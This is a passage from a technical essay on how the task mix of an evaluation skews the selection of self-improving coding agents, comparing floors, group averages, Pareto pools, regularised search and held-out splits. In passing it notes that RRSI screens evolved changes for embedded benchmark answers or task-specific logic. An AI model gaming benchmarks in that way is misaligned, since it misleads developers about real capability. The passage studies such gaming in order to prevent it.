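| Half C and C++, half Rust | 26.8% | 40.1% |

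Claude leads in the published total, but GPT-5 leads for a developer who splits their work between Python and web languages. GPT-5's lead is only about one standard error and could be due to chance. Still, the published total gives this developer no reason to prefer Claude.

Changing the task mix can also reverse the ranking of two scaffolds. With Claude Sonnet 4, Xu and colleagues report 32.9% for Anthropic's Claude Code and 31.8% for SWE-agent. Claude Code's biggest advantage is on configuration and deployment tasks, where it scores 65.5% against SWE-agent's 51.0%. Excluding those tasks and weighting the other seven types equally puts SWE-agent slightly ahead, 30.8% to 30.4%. A self-improving system's choice between these scaffolds would therefore depend partly on how much configuration and deployment work its developer had included in the evaluation.

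The best reply to the objection is to publish each group's score and number of tasks, along with totals under several stated mixes. Readers can then weight the group scores to match their own mix of tasks. Xu and colleagues also recommend reporting how much scores vary between groups. They describe their overall score as an average across task types and report 32.9% for Claude Code, but the plain average of its eight scores is 34.8%, a discrepancy readers can find only because the paper prints all eight.

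A search that ranks agents by a single score still has to use one mix of tasks, but that mix often doesn't need to be exact. In the earlier example, change A adds 5 points on Python alone. Change B is worth more than change A whenever TypeScript makes up more than a seventh of the work, and change C does harm above the same share. Two developers who put TypeScript's share at 30% and 70% would therefore agree about all three changes. If their estimates were 10% and 20%, they would disagree, and it would be worth collecting better data on the work the agent will do.

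## Correcting the selection rule: separate scores, floors and held-out tasks

A developer can also keep the same task set and change how the search uses the results. The first step is to record a separate score for each task group. The table applies five selection rules to the changes from the 54/6 example, in which an agent starts by resolving half of the 54 one-file Python tasks and half of the 6 multi-file TypeScript tasks. The table uses the true resolve rates, without noise.

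| Rule | Change A | Change B | Change C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | +4.5 | +3.0 | +1.5 |
| Group average | +2.5 | +15.0 | −12.5 |
| Worst-group score | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| Total score with a 10-point floor for each group | +4.5 | +3.0 | Rejected |
| Best on some group | Kept for Python | Kept for TypeScript | Dropped, since A matches it on Python and beats it on TypeScript |

Only the plain total accepts C. The closest published tests on self-improving coding agents apply such rules to total scores, data splits or the agent's roles, not to languages. Most of the case for using these rules against composition bias therefore rests on arithmetic and on results from other fields.

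### Group averages and worst groups

With two groups and an even target mix, the group average is the same as full reweighting, so it is just as noisy. It is misleading when equal group weights don't match the mix of work. For a developer whose work is 90% Python, accepting C would be a small gain, but selecting by group average would reject it. The SWE-bench Pro set that Ren and colleagues used has 25 TypeScript tasks and 5 JavaScript tasks, so a group average would count each JavaScript task five times as much as each TypeScript task.

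*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses an equal average to evolve coding agents, but averages over roles, such as writing code and reviewing it.

The worst-group score comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares a model for the least favourable mix of data within some range. The score equals the lowest average that any target mix could produce, because the least favourable mix puts all its weight on the worst group. This makes it attractive when developers can't agree on a target mix.

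But the rule depends only on the worst group's score. In the example, both groups start at 50%, so neither A nor B raises the worst-group score on its own, although the two together would. If an agent starts at 70% on Python and 20% on TypeScript, the rule accepts a change that gains 1 point on TypeScript and loses 40 on Python.

If agents are ranked by their worst-group score, chance may determine which group is worst. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of resolving each task in five groups of 12. Its lowest measured group score will average about 33%, and a different group may come last in each round. The rule also can't rank agents if they all fail every task in the same group. No agent resolved a TypeScript task in *LoLBench*, so every agent would have a worst-group score of zero. DGM, HGM and ELITE don't use this rule, so its value for self-improving coding agents remains untested.

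### Floors and their false alarms

A floor rejects a change if any group's score falls by more than a set margin, however much the other groups gain. This test is unreliable in the 54/6 example, because failing one more TypeScript task lowers that group's score by 17 points. If the parent's and child's results are independent, a 10-point floor on TypeScript rejects C 80% of the time, but it also rejects A 39% of the time and B 7% of the time.

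Adding groups raises the chance of rejecting a harmless change. If such a change has a 10% chance of failing each of five independent floors, the search rejects it 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). To bring the overall false-alarm rate back to 10%, the developer has to lower each group's rate to about 2%, which requires a wider margin. The table gives approximate margins for five groups of 12 tasks, with half the tasks in each group solved.

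| Comparison of parent and child | Standard error of a group's change | Margin for a 10% overall false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks | 20 points | 42 points |
| Same tasks, with results differing on 20% of them | 13 points | 26 points |
| Same tasks, three runs of each agent | 7 points | 15 points |

With a margin of 42 points, an agent that lost 30 points on TypeScript would usually pass the floor. Pairing the tasks and repeating the runs make the floor useful, for about $10 per agent at Ren and colleagues' DeepSeek price. But more runs can't reveal damage to kinds of project missing from the 12 tasks.

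The developer can also pool information across groups. Merging related languages to leave three floors instead of five cuts the false-alarm rate from 41% to 27%. Another method, common in statistics, moves each group's measured change towards the average change:

estimate = λ × group's change + (1 − λ) × average change

Here λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²), where τ is the typical spread of true changes between groups and σ is the standard error of one group's measured change. With τ at 10 points and σ at 13, λ is 0.37. If one group appears to lose 25 points while the average gain is 5, the estimated loss is 6 points. This adjustment prevents many false alarms, but it also understates real losses. If one group truly loses 30 points while the other four gain 5, the estimated loss averages about 12.

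Deciding in advance which groups a change might harm also limits false alarms. *AskALCF* (2026) describes a support assistant for users of high-performance computers. For each change to the assistant, a human reviewer names the cases that should improve and the control cases that should stay the same. A coding system could treat multi-file TypeScript as the target for change B and Python as the control. This reduces the number of floors but doesn't protect groups that nobody named.

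*Self-Harness* (2026) tests coding agents with something closer to a floor, a regression gate meant to block changes that improve one split of a benchmark at the expense of another. Scores rose on both splits in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, including those with SWE-bench Verified. But the benchmarks are not split by language, so within each split a change could still improve results for a common group at the expense of a rare one. *RSIV-Harness* (2026) comes closer to protecting separate groups, but in a different field, turning conversations into charts. It checks a stratified sample of earlier successes and blocks a change that degrades too many of them.

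Some damage is easier to detect with a simple check than with a score. Ren and colleagues found that ELITE's performance collapsed without its automatic validity checks. A developer could add a small project in each language and require the agent to open a file, edit it and run the tests. The Python-only editor from the opening example would fail the TypeScript check almost every time, and the check would carry little risk of a false alarm. It can't detect subtler losses, such as an agent stopping before it has fixed all the affected files.

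### Keeping agents that are best at something

A search can keep every agent that is best on some task or group, instead of choosing one winner. This would preserve B even if A had the higher total, and a later agent could then combine their improvements.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) uses a version of this rule to improve the prompts of a fixed program. It lists the candidates with the highest score on each task and removes those that others dominate. It then picks a parent from the rest, choosing each candidate with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which that candidate has the top score, including ties.

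This does little for a rare group of tasks. When tasks are pass or fail, every candidate that solves a task ties for the lead on it, so each candidate leads on about as many tasks as it solves. On the 54/6 set, the agents with changes A, B and C would lead on about 33, 32 and 31 tasks. Unless another agent dominates it, C's agent would become a parent 97% as often as B's. GEPA also returns the candidate with the highest average score at the end, which would be A's agent here.

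A new candidate must also beat its parent on a small random batch before joining the pool. A batch of five tasks from the 54/6 set has a 58% chance of containing no TypeScript, in which case B could pass only by luck.

One remedy is to pick a task group first, in proportion to the target mix, and then pick from the agents that score best on it. With an even mix, B's agent would be the parent about half the time. But the leader on six tasks may just be lucky. If 80 agents each have a 50% chance of solving any given TypeScript task, there is a 72% chance that at least one solves all six.

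Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA mainly on prompts for question answering, mathematics and following instructions. They also used it to optimise code for specialised processors, which is different from evolving an agent to work on repositories. The rule that chooses a group first adapts their method, and its effect on coding agents is unknown.

### Regularised search

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, try to stop a search from fitting its tasks too closely. They borrow regularisation from machine learning, where a penalty or limit discourages a model from fitting noise. Each new agent can combine up to four edits at the start of a coding run but only one by the end, which makes it easier to tell which edit helped. A language model also reads each change before testing and rejects any that contain answers, task names or other logic specific to the benchmark.

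The acceptance rule then applies a floor to the total score:

new score ≥ best score so far − δ

To set δ, Xia and colleagues repeatedly run the unchanged starting agent and measure how much its score varies. In the coding run, δ was 3 successes out of 178 attempts, or 1.7 percentage points. Comparing each new score with the best so far prevents a series of small losses from adding up. A floor for each language would need the same comparison, but with six tasks, an agent could easily set a record by luck that later agents would fail to match.

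A gain larger than δ can justify extra computation. In the coding run, each additional success allowed the agent 25% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes), on top of a basic 10% allowance. A smaller gain earned no credit, so the agent had to use fewer tokens or contain a new type of component.

With these settings, C's 1.5-point gain would be too small to count. But if C makes the agent stop early on multi-file tasks, as the editor in the opening example did, it may save enough tokens to be accepted anyway. The gains from A and B would both exceed δ. A could use up to 210% more tokens and B only 143% more, although B is worth far more to the developer with an even mix. The rule accounts for noise and token use, but it still gives every task equal weight.

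Xia and colleagues ran the coding search only on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, then tested the agent on SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Opus 4.8, its score on Verified rose from 82.0% to 83.8% (the 95% interval for the gain was 1.1 to 4.0 points), and a second search reached 83.4%. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the score rose from 76.8% to 79.0%. These small but fairly consistent gains suggest that the improvements transfer to repository work, though Verified doesn't test languages other than Python.

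The paper tests the parts of the method only on office and legal work. There, an unregularised search produced an agent that scored 92.8% on the search tasks and averaged 40.3% on three other benchmarks, where the starting agent averaged 39.7%. The full method scored lower on the search tasks, at 90.5%, but averaged 43.6% on the other benchmarks. Removing only the acceptance rules reduced that average to 41.0%. So stricter acceptance can improve transfer, but this comparison doesn't show how much it helps coding agents.

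### Evaluators that change during the search

The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) changes the evaluator as well as the agent. On the DeepSWE tasks, it evolves a coder alongside a reviewer that reads the coder's patches. The benchmark's tests still score the coder, and the reviewer's verdicts provide a second signal.

The search runs in stages, each with a single reviewer. At the end of a stage, a new reviewer takes over only if it scores better on a fixed set of patches whose correctness is known. The system then deletes the scores that depended on the old reviewer, because the two reviewers' standards may differ.

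In principle, a reviewer could notice that a TypeScript patch leaves another package broken even when the tests don't detect it. But the fixed set used to choose reviewers can have composition bias too. If it were 90% Python, a new reviewer that was slightly more accurate on Python patches but much less accurate on TypeScript ones could replace the old one, just as change C raises the total score.

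On 28 held-out DeepSWE tasks, the RQGM coder scored 82.1% and a version of HGM with fixed evaluators scored 75.0%, a difference of two tasks. On 166 held-out Polyglot tasks, they scored 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks. Both results favour RQGM's changing evaluator, but the differences are too small to show that it produces better coders.

Iacob and colleagues also tried changing the tasks during a search. Their agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and some searches added obstacles in later stages. The researchers then tested the agents on a new task, making the robot jump. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five searches on the original walking task. A coding search could add TypeScript tasks in later stages, but robot training is weak evidence that this would work.

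### Held-out languages and repositories

A good selection rule can still produce an agent that works only on the search tasks. Held-out tasks can show how far its improvements extend. New tasks from the same repositories test whether the agent has overfitted to individual tasks. New repositories in the same languages test whether it depends on particular projects, and a new language tests whether its tools work beyond the languages used in the search. For the developer who uses Python and TypeScript, it makes sense to keep both languages in the search, hold out some repositories in each, and use Java or Go as the unseen language.

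Iacob and colleagues assigned each DeepSWE repository to a single split and matched the splits by difficulty and by the share of tasks in each language. Their final test therefore includes unseen projects but no unseen languages, and its 28 tasks are too few to give a useful score for each of the benchmark's five languages.

Held-out tasks become search tasks as soon as their results affect a decision. If a developer tests ten equally good agents on 100 held-out tasks and picks the highest scorer, that agent's score will exceed its true resolve rate by about 8 points on average. Held-out tasks also become search tasks when they are used to enforce a floor. If *Self-Harness* uses its "held-out" split to reject changes, as the description of its gate implies, that split is part of the search set by the definition used here.

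A developer therefore needs one set of tasks for occasional decisions and another for the final test. In a text-classification experiment, *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) uses validation examples only at the end of each phase and the test set only for the final evaluation. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing the changed agent with a frozen one on held-out tasks under matched conditions, and reporting losses and costs as well as gains.

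Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They used 45 tasks to improve the scaffold, 10 to choose a version and 34 for the final test. The average final-test score across three models was 63.2% both before and after the search.

This result is a reason not to trust search scores, but it doesn't show that scaffold search can never generalise. The search was limited to five rounds, and one extra success on the ten validation tasks moved a score by 10 points. With 34 test tasks, a true gain of a few points could have gone unnoticed. The experiment used only one search method, AHE, which also failed to improve the average on unfamiliar benchmarks in Xia and colleagues' office-work comparison. RRSI's gains on Verified suggest that generalisation depends on the search method.

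Wang and colleagues also compared scaffold search with making five attempts at each task. The models chose among their own attempts without access to the tests, which raised the average score from 68.2% to 72.3%. The evolved scaffold scored 67.4%. Five attempts require more computation on every future task, whereas a developer runs a scaffold search only once. In a fair test, the starting agent gets as many attempts as the evolved one, because otherwise a gain from extra attempts can be mistaken for a better scaffold.

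### Separate scaffolds for each language

A more radical answer is to evolve separate Python and TypeScript agents instead of seeking one scaffold that suits every language. A router, a small program, would then assign each issue to one of the agents. Under an even mix of the two languages, using A's agent for Python and B's for TypeScript would resolve 67.5% of issues. B's agent alone would resolve 65%, so routing adds only 2.5 points.

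The benefit can be larger when scaffolds have very different strengths. Yang and colleagues reported that, with GPT-4o, Agentless did better on Python and SWE-agent did better on JavaScript. If half the work were in each language, Agentless would average 21.0%, SWE-agent 17.5% and a perfect router 25.4%. Those scaffolds were built by hand, though, and a self-improving search might not find specialists that differ as much.

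Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that automatic specialisation can work, though only in games. They let an agent revise its scaffold separately for each game in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score rose from 43.3 with a fixed scaffold to 77.5. But on Terminal-Bench, with access to the tests, adapting the scaffold to each task scored 75.5%, slightly below the 76.9% from repeatedly revising the solution with a fixed scaffold. The games gave detailed feedback and required agents to learn new rules. Fixing a TypeScript project may have more in common with the terminal tasks, because models can already use the language and the usual tools.

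The RQGM runs give little reason to separate coding agents. The agent best at writing code did no better on held-out coding tasks than the one with the best average across writing and reviewing. On DeepSWE they were the same agent. About 83% of accepted code changes in the DeepSWE run and 90% in the Polyglot run affected code shared by the writing and reviewing roles. Python and TypeScript agents could probably share much of their code too, such as tools for editing files and handling long output.

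Separate scaffolds also need more upkeep. A fix to the file editor has to go into every copy, and a new language model may require another search for each scaffold. The router can make mistakes because it has to choose a scaffold before anyone knows which files the solution will touch. This is especially a problem when a feature needs changes to both a Python server and a TypeScript website.

But a shared scaffold can become overloaded. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) finds that agents can get worse at tasks as developers add tools, skills or other agents to the system around them. Adding TypeScript tools could therefore make an agent worse at Python tasks, even if nobody changes the Python tools.

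A compromise is to share the basic scaffold and load a separate module for each language, with its own instructions, build commands and tests. If the TypeScript module never loads for Python-only tasks, changing it can't affect them. The search can then use all its test runs for that change on TypeScript and mixed-language tasks, and it doesn't need a Python floor, which could cause false alarms. Changes to the shared scaffold still need testing in every language.
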